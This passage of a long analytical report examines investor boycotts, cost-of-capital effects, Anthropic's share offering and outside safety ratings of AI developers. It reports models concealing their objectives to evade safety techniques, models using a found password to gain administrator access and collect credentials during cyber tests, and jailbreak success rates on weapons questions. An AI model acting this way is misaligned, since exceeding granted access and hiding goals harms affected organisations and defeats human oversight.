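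- MRP, the market risk premium, is the extra yearly return that investors expect from shares compared with a safe asset.
- V_D is the dirty companies' share of the stock market's total value.
- γ is the fraction of investors' wealth that joins the boycott, so γ/(1 − γ) is the boycotters' wealth for each dollar that other investors have.
- ρ is the correlation between the returns on dirty and clean shares, so 1 − ρ² is the part of the dirty shares' variation that clean shares cannot reproduce.

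To apply the formula, Berk and van Binsbergen counted American companies as clean if they were in FTSE4Good, an index that screens companies on ESG criteria. Companies that failed the screen made up 27% of the value of the broader FTSE index, and the correlation between the two groups was 0.93. ESG funds held about 2% of the money in mutual funds, and the historical risk premium was 6%. With these values, the boycott raises the dirty companies' relative cost of capital by 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points. A company that used to pay 8% for capital would pay about 8.004%.

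The result stays small under most other assumptions. Industry groups estimate the share of sustainable investors to be as high as 33%, which would give an increase of 10.6 basis points. If the dirty group includes only shares that no socially conscious fund holds, the estimate is 0.79 basis points. Berk and van Binsbergen conclude that boycotters would need to control over 80% of the market to have a significant effect. At 80%, the formula gives an increase of about 0.9 percentage points.

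The paper also examined companies that entered or left the FTSE4Good index between 2002 and 2021. Joining raised a company's share price by only 0.24%, which was not statistically different from zero. This is a fairly weak test of a large boycott because joining the index brought a company few new buyers. The largest fund that tracks the index held only $12 billion in 2021, when the stock market was worth about $50 trillion.

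### Why other estimates are larger

The formula assumes that everyone outside the boycott will buy more dirty shares if the price is low enough, but index funds will not, because they follow their index. *The Impact of Green Investors on Stock Prices* (Cheng, Jondeau and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a model in which only active investors buy what green investors sell.

This can make a tenfold difference. In Cheng and colleagues' upper case, green investors own 15% of the market, index funds and similar investors own 76.5%, and active investors own 8.5%. Berk and van Binsbergen's formula would spread the unwanted shares over the other 85% of the market, so γ/(1 − γ) would be about 0.18. If only the active investors buy the shares, the corresponding ratio is 15/8.5, or about 1.8.

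Cheng and colleagues find that, at the lower end of their assumptions, the boycott raises the most polluting companies' cost of capital by 1 to 2 basis points, close to the earlier estimate. At the upper end, the increase is 18 to 24 basis points, or 41 to 49 if green investors came to own 30% of the market. The increase is larger if new climate laws could hurt all polluting companies at once, because investors cannot avoid that risk by spreading their money among those companies. With large climate shocks, the model gives an increase of 93 to 136 basis points, but Cheng and colleagues know of no data on how large such shocks are.

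Evidence from trades also suggests that buyers are harder to find than the simple formula implies. *Flow-Driven ESG Returns* (van der Beck, 2023) estimates that each dollar flowing into ESG shares raises their total market value by $0.70. If other investors were willing to swap one share for another, that money would barely have moved the price.

Managers perceive a much larger gap in the cost of capital. Gormsen, Huber and Oh (2024), in *Climate Capitalists*, collected the cost-of-capital figures that managers gave on conference calls with investors. Before 2016, companies with high and low environmental scores reported about the same cost. After 2016, the greener companies reported a cost 1 percentage point lower on average, and the gap reached 2 points in 2023. Some large energy companies also began using a lower cost of capital for their renewable divisions than for fossil-fuel ones.

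These figures matter because managers use their own estimates, right or wrong, when they decide what to build. But the figures do not show that boycotts caused the gap. Climate policy changed over the same years, and investors may have come to see polluting companies as riskier, which would raise their cost of capital even without a boycott. Gormsen and colleagues do not try to identify the cause. They cite estimates that the gap would have to reach 6 to 10 points to work as well as a suitable carbon tax.

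Studies of share returns are inconclusive. Among the earlier results that Cheng and colleagues review, the boycott of companies doing business in apartheid South Africa had weak effects on share prices, while alcohol, tobacco and gaming shares returned an extra 2.5 percentage points a year. That extra return may partly be a reward for risk. For boycotts of today's size, an effect on the cost of capital of about 1 to 25 basis points seems reasonable. An effect that small would be hard to detect in a company's investment decisions, and Berg, Heeb and Kölbel found no significant change in capital spending after MSCI downgrades.

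### When dearer capital makes a company dirtier

If a boycott did raise a polluting company's cost of capital substantially, the company would tend to pollute more for each unit it produces, according to Hartzmark and Shue's *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (2026). Green companies hardly change when their capital becomes cheaper, since they have little pollution left to cut.

This is probably because clean production usually costs more at the start and pays off later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cement maker has $100 million to spend. It can patch up its old kiln and get back $112 million in a year, or build a cleaner kiln and get back $180 million in ten years. If capital costs 5% a year, the patched kiln is worth about $107 million today and the cleaner one about $111 million, so the company builds the cleaner kiln. If capital costs 7%, the patched kiln is worth about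 $105 million and the cleaner one only about $92 million, so the company patches up the old kiln instead.

Hartzmark and Shue compared "brown" companies, the fifth with the highest emissions relative to revenue, with "green" companies, the fifth with the lowest. Brown companies emitted 261 times as much on average as green companies of similar size. Brown companies' emissions per unit of output rose when returns in their industry fell, which made money harder to raise, and when the companies came close to financial distress.

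A bad year for an industry can change much besides the cost of capital, so the researchers looked for changes in funding costs that were less mixed with other effects. One test used shifts in investors' demand for dividends. When that demand grows, companies that pay high dividends can raise money more cheaply for reasons unrelated to their pollution. Brown companies again became cleaner when capital was cheap and dirtier when it was expensive.

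Two American companies show the difference in scale. Travelers, an insurer, emitted 33,477 tonnes of carbon in 2021, while Martin Marietta, which makes building materials, emitted about 5.1 million. Eliminating all of Travelers' emissions would save less carbon than a 1% cut at Martin Marietta. If Martin Marietta undid the efficiency gains it had made since 2016, its emissions would rise by about a million tonnes, or 30 times Travelers' total.

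A boycott could still work if investors promised to return once a company cleaned up. Hartzmark and Shue find that sustainable funds have offered companies little reward for doing so. The funds favour companies with large percentage cuts in emissions, which are easiest for companies that emit almost nothing. Even for the same percentage cut, the funds reward green companies more than brown ones.

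These results do not prove that divestment does more harm than good. Hartzmark and Shue measured emissions per unit of output, and they accept that if capital became expensive enough, polluting companies would shrink and emit less in total. They also studied funding changes of every kind, most of which had nothing to do with sustainable investors.

More expensive capital could make an AI developer's work either safer or more dangerous. Safety research costs money now and may never earn any, so a developer short of cash might cut it and release its next model early. But training a frontier model also requires a huge outlay before any revenue arrives, so more expensive capital could delay the largest training runs. A developer's most dangerous project may also be its most expensive, whereas in the kiln example the cleaner option was the one that needed a large initial outlay.

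### A worked example for a frontier developer

Suppose a developer is worth $1.5 trillion, Anthropic's expected value at its share offering according to *The AI backlash is hitting sustainable investors* (Ellmen, 2026), and has revenue of $5 billion a month. It could release its next leading model now or test it for three more months. If the new model would raise revenue by a fifth, or $1 billion a month, releasing it now would bring in an extra $3 billion. The revenue figures are invented, and the example assumes that the developer faces this choice about once a year.

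First suppose that AI companies were a small sector making up 2% of the stock market. With the original values of 6% for the risk premium, 2% for the boycotters and 0.93 for the correlation, the formula gives an extra return of 0.03 basis points. If investors demanded that extra return on the developer's whole value, the developer would pay about $5 million a year.

Caldecott (2026), in *What do investors believe about AI?*, calculates that seven AI companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and SpaceX) make up about a fifth of the MSCI World index of large companies in developed countries. Only some of them train frontier models, and the others mainly sell chips or computing power. If investors boycotted all seven along with our developer, V_D would rise from 2% to 20%, and the effect would be ten times as large.

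A group this large is probably also harder to replace with other shares. If investors sell a small chemicals sector, they can buy other industrial companies whose shares behave similarly. There may be no other group of comparable size that rises and falls with AI spending. Lowering the correlation from 0.93 to 0.8, the value from Berk and van Binsbergen's other calculation, multiplies the effect by another 2.7.

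The table gives the resulting funding costs. The last column applies the increase only to $50 billion of new money, because a company does not pay more for money it has already raised.

| Assumptions | Rise in cost of capital (basis points) | Yearly cost on the whole $1.5 trillion | Yearly cost on $50 billion of new money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small sector, 2% of investors boycott | 0.03 | $5 million | $0.2 million |
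| A fifth of the market, 2% boycott | 0.9 | $130 million | $4 million |
| A fifth of the market, 33% boycott | 21 | $3.2 billion | $106 million |
| Cheng and colleagues' upper case, 15% green investors | 18 to 24 | $2.7 to $3.6 billion | $90 to $120 million |

If 2% of investors boycotted, the developer would lose at most $130 million a year and gain $3 billion by releasing early. The short formula doesn't account for the possibility that AI shares are more volatile than the market. If they were one and a half times as volatile, the annual loss would rise to about $300 million, still a tenth of the gain.

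The boycott would need about 32% of investors' money to raise the developer's funding cost by $3 billion. If half of the extra revenue went on computing and other costs, 19% would be enough. Both figures rest on the generous assumption that the higher return applies to the developer's whole value. If it applied only to the new money, matching the full $3 billion would take about 93% of investors' money.

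The upper case from Cheng and colleagues is more favourable to the boycott, because the boycott costs the whole company roughly as much as it gains from early release. Their figures are for a boycott of only a tenth of companies, and they find that the price of the largest of the most polluting companies falls two to three times as far as in their main calculation. A boycott of AI companies could therefore have a larger effect than the table shows. But the upper case requires 15% of the market to join and nearly everyone else to trade very little.

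Even a costly boycott would not make the developer wait unless waiting ended the boycott. If investors refuse to hold any AI company whatever it does, the developer pays the same whether or not it tests for three more months, so it may as well take the $3 billion. To change the decision, investors would have to know about the extra testing and buy the developer's shares again because of it.

The size of the AI sector also makes a boycott expensive to join. An investor who sells a fifth of a world index can fall far behind the index when those companies do well. In 2025, for example, sustainability indexes generally underperformed in a market led by large AI companies, according to Morningstar's *Sustainability Indexes Left Behind by AI & Mega-Cap Led Market* (2026).

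### Funding from suppliers and governments

A frontier developer can also raise money from backers who want more than a return on their shares. Amazon and Google, which sell computing power to Anthropic, invested in it while it was private. A supplier can gain from such an investment even if the shares do badly.

Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it all on the chipmaker's chips, and those chips cost $4 billion to make. The chipmaker gets its $10 billion back as sales and also owns the shares. If it would not have sold those chips otherwise, it needs the shares to be worth only $4 billion to break even. It can therefore accept terms that an ordinary investor would refuse.

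Sovereign funds, which invest on behalf of governments, may want domestic jobs, access to the technology or influence over the company. A state-backed fund has already invested in DeepSeek. The formula assumes that investors outside the boycott care only about risk and return, so it may overstate how much a boycott costs a developer with such backers.

Such money has limits, as OpenAI's reduced fundraising target shows. Most large suppliers are also listed companies, and a boycott that covered them could reduce what they have to invest. Such a boycott does not seem to be happening. Only a handful of managers of active exchange-traded funds decisively changed their Nvidia holdings in November 2026, when the chipmaker was in serious trouble, according to *Nvidia Is in Crisis. But Active ETF Managers Aren’t Blinking* (Shannon, 2026). Those were mostly ordinary funds with no duty to consider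 sustainability.

Berk and van Binsbergen think investors who want to change companies should usually buy shares and vote them. They also recommend paying for worthwhile projects that would lose money, since nobody else will fund those. Refusing to fund a profitable project achieves little because other investors will fund it instead. By this reasoning, a foundation would do more good by paying for safety research with no commercial value than by declining to buy a developer's shares.

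### What sustainable funds hold

Sustainable funds had a record $4.24 trillion in assets by the middle of 2026, according to Morgan Stanley's *Sustainable Funds Outperformed Traditional Peers in First Half 2026* (2026). Little of the growth came from new money. The funds took in a net $800 million in the first quarter (including China) and $3.7 billion in the second (excluding China), according to Morningstar's *Global Sustainable Fund Flows Q2 2026* (2026).

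Many sustainable funds own AI companies. Ellmen traces this to the early 2000s, when fund managers came to regard technology companies as good employers that polluted little. In Portfolio Adviser's *‘A short-term hit for long-term benefit’*, one sustainable fund manager estimates that technology and power companies make up about a quarter of his portfolio. Patrick O'Hara of LGPS Central, which manages more than £90 billion for British local government pension funds, told Trustnet, "There is a bit of a tech problem in sustainable funds."

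Some investors with a social mission have bought into a frontier developer. In 2024 the Ford Foundation, Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation together paid $7.5 million for Anthropic shares. They felt the company's mission suited their own, and the share price has since risen about fiftyfold, according to a report that Ellmen cites.

No one seems to have published totals for the AI shares that sustainable funds sold in 2026, and press reports describe more argument than selling. In March, *Sustainable fund managers defend their tech-heavy portfolios* (Hawker, 2026) reported that many of the funds remained invested despite growing unease. The 2% in the worked example is therefore probably too high for a boycott of AI. If half of that money stayed invested, the developer's yearly cost would fall from $130 million to about $65 million.

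Large investors have asked for better governance instead. In October a coalition with more than $11 trillion in assets published what it expects of companies on AI, including board oversight and evidence that they carry out their policies. Caldecott considers the statement important but notes that the coalition takes no position in it on the questions that divide investors.

The funds also worry mostly about things other than catastrophe. Hawker lists greenhouse gas emissions, data privacy and the use of AI in weapons. Ellmen adds social media addiction, job losses and doubts about whether people can control AI. A developer that lost investors over its emissions could win them back by buying clean electricity, without changing how it trains or tests its models.

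## Anthropic's share offering: what investors were told and what they did

In November 2026, investors bought $81.3 billion of new shares in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in the largest share offering on record. Less than a month earlier, the company had warned them in writing that advanced AI could endanger humanity. The sale is a more direct test than any boycott of whether such a warning makes a frontier developer harder to fund. Anthropic had no trouble raising the money, but nobody knows what investors would have paid without the warnings, and a share price may barely reflect the risk of extinction.

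### The warnings in September

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft of Form S-1, the filing that contains the prospectus. Its most damaging publicity about safety came three months later. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had helped train models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He considered the risk from current models low but said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people.

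State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026), which recounts the exchange, pointed out that Anthropic would soon have to describe the same danger in a document that carries legal liability. Using its own researchers' words would help hostile lawyers and short sellers, while using milder ones would leave a senior employee on record contradicting the filing. The article predicted that Anthropic would present catastrophe as a matter of regulation, reputation and lawsuits.

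Some people suspected a publicity stunt. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Darren Jones, a British minister, wrote that views ranged from fears of "the end of humanity" to claims of "marketing hype" ahead of companies' share listings. State of AI replied that no bank preparing a share sale wants a headline saying its client has no plan for the worst case.

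At least one large investor asked for a delay. In mid-October, Mark Levine, the New York City comptroller, who oversees the city's pension funds, urged Anthropic to pause the offering until it had resolved concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development (Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*). Anthropic contacted him within days (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO*, 2026) but did not pause the offering.

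### Ninety-three pages of risk factors

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October. Of its 335 pages, 93 contain risk factors, which are warnings about what could harm a company or its shares. SpaceX used 38 pages out of more than 250, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts Anthropic's risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 when Meta went public. Length is a poor measure of how much Anthropic disclosed about safety, because the section also covers slowing growth, staff departures and local opposition to data centres.

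In a short passage on extinction, Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised", both inside the company and elsewhere, that advanced AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Other passages are more specific. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Anthropic said its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". Claude also does a growing share of the company's research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect it.

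Anthropic also warned that the losses from a catastrophic AI incident would exceed what any single insurer, and possibly the whole industry, could cover. This weakens Tomei and colleagues' argument that insurers would reward safer systems, because insurers have no reason to charge for the part of a loss they won't cover.

State of AI's prediction was half right. Anthropic did mention existential risk, but it usually then described the harm to its own business. For example, it warned that if its models outpaced its safety measures, this could lead to "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm". The law requires this focus on the business because a prospectus follows single materiality. Anthropic also warned that an accident at a rival could hurt it by provoking a public backlash and sweeping regulation of the industry.

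### Which disclosures were new?

Most of the new facts concerned money and control. Investors learned that Anthropic had committed about $750 billion to computing, some of it under contracts that require minimum payments regardless of demand. They also learned how firmly the founders would control the company, which PitchBook (2026) had listed as unknown before the filing. The computing contracts bear indirectly on safety, because a developer that must pay for computers whether or not customers use them loses more by delaying a release.

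The most alarming facts Anthropic gave investors about its models were already public. It told them that four models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One model used a password it had found to become an administrator, then collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. It had already reported intrusions of this kind and taken them into account in the August 2026 edition of its risk report. In that report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to Webull.

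Anthropic also told investors that its best models could give meaningful help to people trying to build chemical or biological weapons. In February, Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) had reported that two Claude models knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons in tests. Investors could have learned a good deal about the company's safety practices from its August report. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the August report covered a case in which unrestricted AI agents had access to sensitive resources and nobody was monitoring them.

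The mine-safety rule showed that repeating a known fact can still matter, but the press had already covered Anthropic's tests. The main change for Anthropic was that it could now be sued if its account of the tests was wrong.

The remaining warnings are general. Anthropic wrote that AI systems might "take harmful actions independently and at scale", and that its views on safety might provoke a political backlash. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) singles out the second warning. Such statements can hardly turn out to be false, and any frontier developer could make most of them, so they don't help a rater tell a careful company from a reckless one.

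### How a warning protects the company

Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue if the filing misstated a material fact or misled them by omitting one. They do not have to prove that the company intended to deceive. Describing a risk in the filing gives the company a defence. If Anthropic's shares halved after one of its models caused a serious accident, a shareholder who claimed the company had hidden the danger would have to explain why the filing's warnings about it were not enough. American courts also accept that a specific warning can protect a company from liability for an optimistic forecast that turns out wrong.

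The defence is much weaker if a company describes something as possible when it has already happened. In 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Facebook over a warning that outsiders might misuse its users' data, because the shareholders alleged that Facebook already knew of such misuse. The threat of such lawsuits gives companies a reason to disclose problems that have already occurred, which may explain some of Anthropic's careful phrasing. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented".

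Only people who bought shares can recover money under this law, and they can recover no more than the offer price, which totals $81.3 billion for all the shares in Anthropic's offering. Someone harmed by one of Anthropic's models would have to sue under other laws.

Research on risk factors suggests that lawyers have good reason to write long and general ones. Cazier, McMullin and Treu (2021) found in *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* that judges and the SEC were less likely to criticise longer risk factors with more standard wording. Investors seem to prefer specific ones. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) found in *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* that share prices reacted more strongly to annual reports whose risk factors named particular people, places and amounts. If the same holds for share offerings, the account of the stolen password was more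 informative to investors than the sentence about humanity.

### Was the filing candid?

Mills calls the prospectus "an unusually candid warning" and says no other company in modern history has gone to such extremes. Anthropic admitted a conflict that many companies would have left out. Its success depends on building the best models, but those models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" the matching safety measures.

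Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the company played the danger down "quite a lot". He thinks Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem, tries to sound like a normal business and understates how much it would pay for safety. Yet he finds that the core of its business plan is recursive self-improvement, the development that most worries Hubinger, in which AI is used to build better AI.

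Anthropic's prospectus is remarkably frank compared with other prospectuses, but evasive compared with what the company's own leaders say. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. An investor who reads that "concerns have been raised" learns that somebody is worried, but not how worried, or whether the management agrees. Mowshowitz's comparison with the leaders' statements is more useful for judging the filing as a safety signal, because almost any mention of extinction would look frank beside an ordinary prospectus.

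### The critics' statement and the first day of trading

On 18 November, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Its signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart and the founder of a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. About 430 people had signed by the next evening, according to *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026).

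According to *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026), the Center charged that Anthropic had warned about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, that in February it had dropped its commitments to pause development on its own, and that it had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. A company spokesperson told Nolan (2026), for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that Anthropic wants to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful developer can succeed commercially.

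That evening Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and increased the number on sale from 825 million to 980 million, according to *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026). The offering raised about $81 billion, compared with the roughly $61 billion the original plan would have raised at the middle of the range. The price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion.

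The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). The closing price was 17% above the offer price, on a day when worries about AI pushed the main US share indexes to seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Outside Anthropic's headquarters, more than 100 protesters, including Coxon, demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement.

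The critics' statement probably came too late to affect the offer price, because banks collect most orders in the days before they set it. First-day buyers could have read it, but its charges were mostly familiar. The sceptical investors Krudy quotes objected on financial grounds. Will Hobbs of the investment firm Brooks Macdonald thought the valuation "too rich" given the uncertainty about competition and market size. The investor Ken Fisher said people can often buy a company's shares on better terms long after it lists.

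### Why extinction is hard to price

An investor could believe Hubinger's 10% estimate and still pay full price for the shares. Suppose a share in an AI developer and a government bond will both be worth $100 on the same day next year, unless AI kills everyone first, which has a 10% chance of happening. If it happens, neither is any use to its owner. The investor therefore has no financial reason to prefer the bond, and the two should sell for the same price.

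If the risk is instead a 10% chance of a lesser catastrophe, which kills many people and bankrupts the developer but leaves most investors alive, the bond still pays after the catastrophe and the share does not. The share is therefore worth about $90 for every $100 of the bond's value, though investors who dislike risk would pay somewhat less. Because limited liability caps shareholders' losses, the share is worth the same whether the catastrophe does $2 trillion of damage or $20 trillion.

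Suppose the developer can halve either risk with extra testing that costs $3 a share.

| Share value compared with a $100 bond | 10% chance of extinction | 10% chance of a lesser catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Without the extra testing | $100 | $90 |
| With the extra testing | $97 | about $92 |

If the danger is the lesser catastrophe, shareholders gain from the testing, because each share then has a 95% chance of being worth $97. If the danger is extinction, the testing lowers the share price, even though it removes a 5% chance that everybody dies. Even for the lesser catastrophe, if the testing cost $6 a share, the price would fall to about $89, and shareholders would lose money however many lives the testing saved.

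Investors presumably want to stay alive, so some may refuse to buy. But one fund's refusal hardly changes the odds of extinction, so the fund gives up a profit for almost no added safety. Widespread fear of extinction might also lead people to save less and spend more now. That could lower share and bond prices generally, but it would not lower the price of an AI developer's shares relative to other companies' shares.

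Talk of extinction can still affect the share price through events that investors would survive. After a frightening report, a government might ban certain kinds of training, or customers might leave. A fall in the price would then reflect the expected cost of the ban or the lost business, not the chance of extinction.

### What the share price shows

Two comparisons seem to show how investors took the September warnings, but they point in opposite directions. Private investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), so its value rose by about 55% over a period that included the warnings. In early September, however, bankers were discussing a valuation of up to $2 trillion, and the offer price valued the company at a quarter less than that.

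Neither comparison isolates the effect of the warnings. Anthropic's revenue was $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $4.6 billion in all of 2025, which could explain the rise. Growth then slowed in the third quarter and investors became nervous about AI shares in general, which could explain why the price fell short of the bankers' highest figure. Everyone who bought at $83 could have known about the warnings, and there was no similar company without such warnings to compare Anthropic with. If investors would otherwise have paid $90, the warnings reduced Anthropic's value by about $125 billion, but it is impossible to tell from the $83 price alone whether this happened.

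Later trading is no easier to interpret. On 24 November the shares fell as low as $75.61 and closed at $81.91, below the $83 offer price (Faridi, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*, 2026). Inquisitr reported that the cause was not immediately clear (*Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off*, 2026), while Sunil described the fall as part of a wider retreat from AI shares (*Anthropic shares fall below $83 IPO price as AI stock selloff deepens*, 2026). On 4 December the shares rose 11% to close at $91.88 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading*, 2026). When one company's shares can move 11% in a day, a reaction as small as the average fall after a mine-safety notice would be undetectable.

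Researchers could learn more from how the price moves immediately after unexpected safety news. They could have measured something similar before the listing, when people were betting on Anthropic's value in prediction markets. Mowshowitz notes that these bets implied a fall in value of about 4% when the third-quarter revenue figures came out. A comparable figure for the days after Coxon's resignation would be better evidence than the offer price.

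The sale shows that the warnings did not seriously limit Anthropic's access to money. Even if they had cut the share price from $90 to $83, the company would have raised about $7 billion less on the 980 million shares it sold, and it could have made up the difference by selling about 8% more shares.

### Has Anthropic changed its conduct?

No public evidence so far shows that the filing made Anthropic delay a model, abandon a training run or accept any other costly restriction. The clearest recent change to its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, loosened the rules in February, months before the company submitted the first draft of the filing. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the company withdrew its commitment not to release potentially unsafe models. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the world could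 become less safe. A prospectus does not solve this problem, which is known as leakage.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic accepts embedded evaluators in the filing but will not slow frontier model development unless the rest of the industry does too. The evaluators could constrain Anthropic if they were able to delay a release. But crediting investors with that constraint would require evidence that Anthropic made the promise to win over investors.

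SOC Investment Group publicly urged caution about the offering. On the day Anthropic priced its shares, officials from five Democratic-led states pressed the company to explain how it could warn of catastrophe and still go public, according to the Chinese financial site Eastmoney (2026). The offering went ahead the next day. Experts interviewed for *Anthropic IPO tests AI safety promises as profits loom* (Ortutay, 2026) said the company's governance gives it wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society.

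It is too early to conclude that the filing will have no effect. By early December it had been public for less than six weeks, whereas the mine-safety study followed companies for several years. Some effects could also be hard to see from outside. For example, an executive who must approve a description of the company's safeguards may ask the engineers harder questions about them.

As a listed company, Anthropic must now tell investors about material changes in its risks. If it learns of another serious intrusion by a model and still describes such events as merely possible, shareholders may sue. The threat of a lawsuit gives it a reason not to hide accidents, but securities law does not require it to stop building the model that caused them.

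## Ratings of AI developers' safety

Several outside organisations rate AI developers, so Anthropic's investors did not have to rely on the company's own account of its safety. In 2026 Anthropic came first in a widely reported safety index, while the ESG rater Sustainalytics classed it as high risk. Both ratings can be right, because the raters measure different things. Some score what a developer has written, some ask experts to judge its practices, some test its models, and some estimate what its owners could lose. Their ratings have had a clearer effect on what developers publish than on what they do.

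### Scores for written policies

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. The study, from the AI risk management non-profit SaferAI, adapts its criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance of the whole process. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it never mentions and 100% if it meets the highest standard. A promise that the company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may consider" it.

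The scores are low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic has the highest at 34%, OpenAI has 33%, and Cohere has the lowest at 8%. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would still score only 54%. No company commits to a process for finding kinds of risk not already on its list, and most describe no safeguards against loss of control, only research they hope to do.

These ratings score developers on what they promise. A developer can score well for having danger thresholds even if it sets them too high to flag any dangerous model. It may also break its promises. For example, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests, although its framework committed it to sharing test results.

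*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose, using 100 indicators that cover training data, computing power, the models themselves and how people use them. The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36. Wan and colleagues suspect that large developers want to avoid a very low rank but see little to gain from a high one. A perfect score would not mean that a developer is safe, because a company can fully disclose how it trained a dangerous model.

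### A panel and a questionnaire

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has a broader scope, covering nine companies with 37 indicators in six domains. The Institute is a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI. Its staff collect public evidence and send each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then grade the companies in the domains they know, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0), and decide for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averages the grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores.

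In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic scored 2.66 (a C+), OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. The Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud scored 0.88 and 0.87. xAI, DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral received failing grades.

Existential safety is the domain closest to catastrophic risk and includes a company's plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. No company scored above a D+ in it. The domain makes up only a sixth of the overall score, so it has little influence on which company ranks first. If the panel had given Anthropic an F in this domain instead of a D+, the company's overall score would have dropped by about 0.2 and it would still have ranked first.

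The five companies that answered the survey took the first five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also helps a company's score directly because it is one of the ten indicators in the information-sharing domain. A company can also use its answers to fill gaps that the panel might otherwise hold against it. If the ten indicators counted equally, answering would raise a company's overall score by up to 0.07 points. Z.ai, which answered, finished 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did not. The Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report and has to assume it is true.

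### Scores from testing models

Other raters test the models instead of assessing developers' paperwork. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index on 1 December that combines four public tests with one of the company's own, in which testers use common tricks to get round a model's refusals. The score also counts how often a model answers similar but harmless requests, since a model that refused everything would be useless, but refusals of harmful requests carry more weight. The first version covers harms that almost everyone condemns, such as child abuse and weapons of mass destruction. It leaves deception, theft of the model and malicious use of software tools for later versions, so for now it has little bearing on loss of control.

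Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often a single attack gets past a model's safeguards. Gray Swan, an AI security company, keeps its test questions private, which makes it harder to train a model on them. In November 2026, attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7% of the time against Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. That is a fourfold difference, but attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent chance of success, at least one of 50 attempts would succeed about 95% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon and about 51% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

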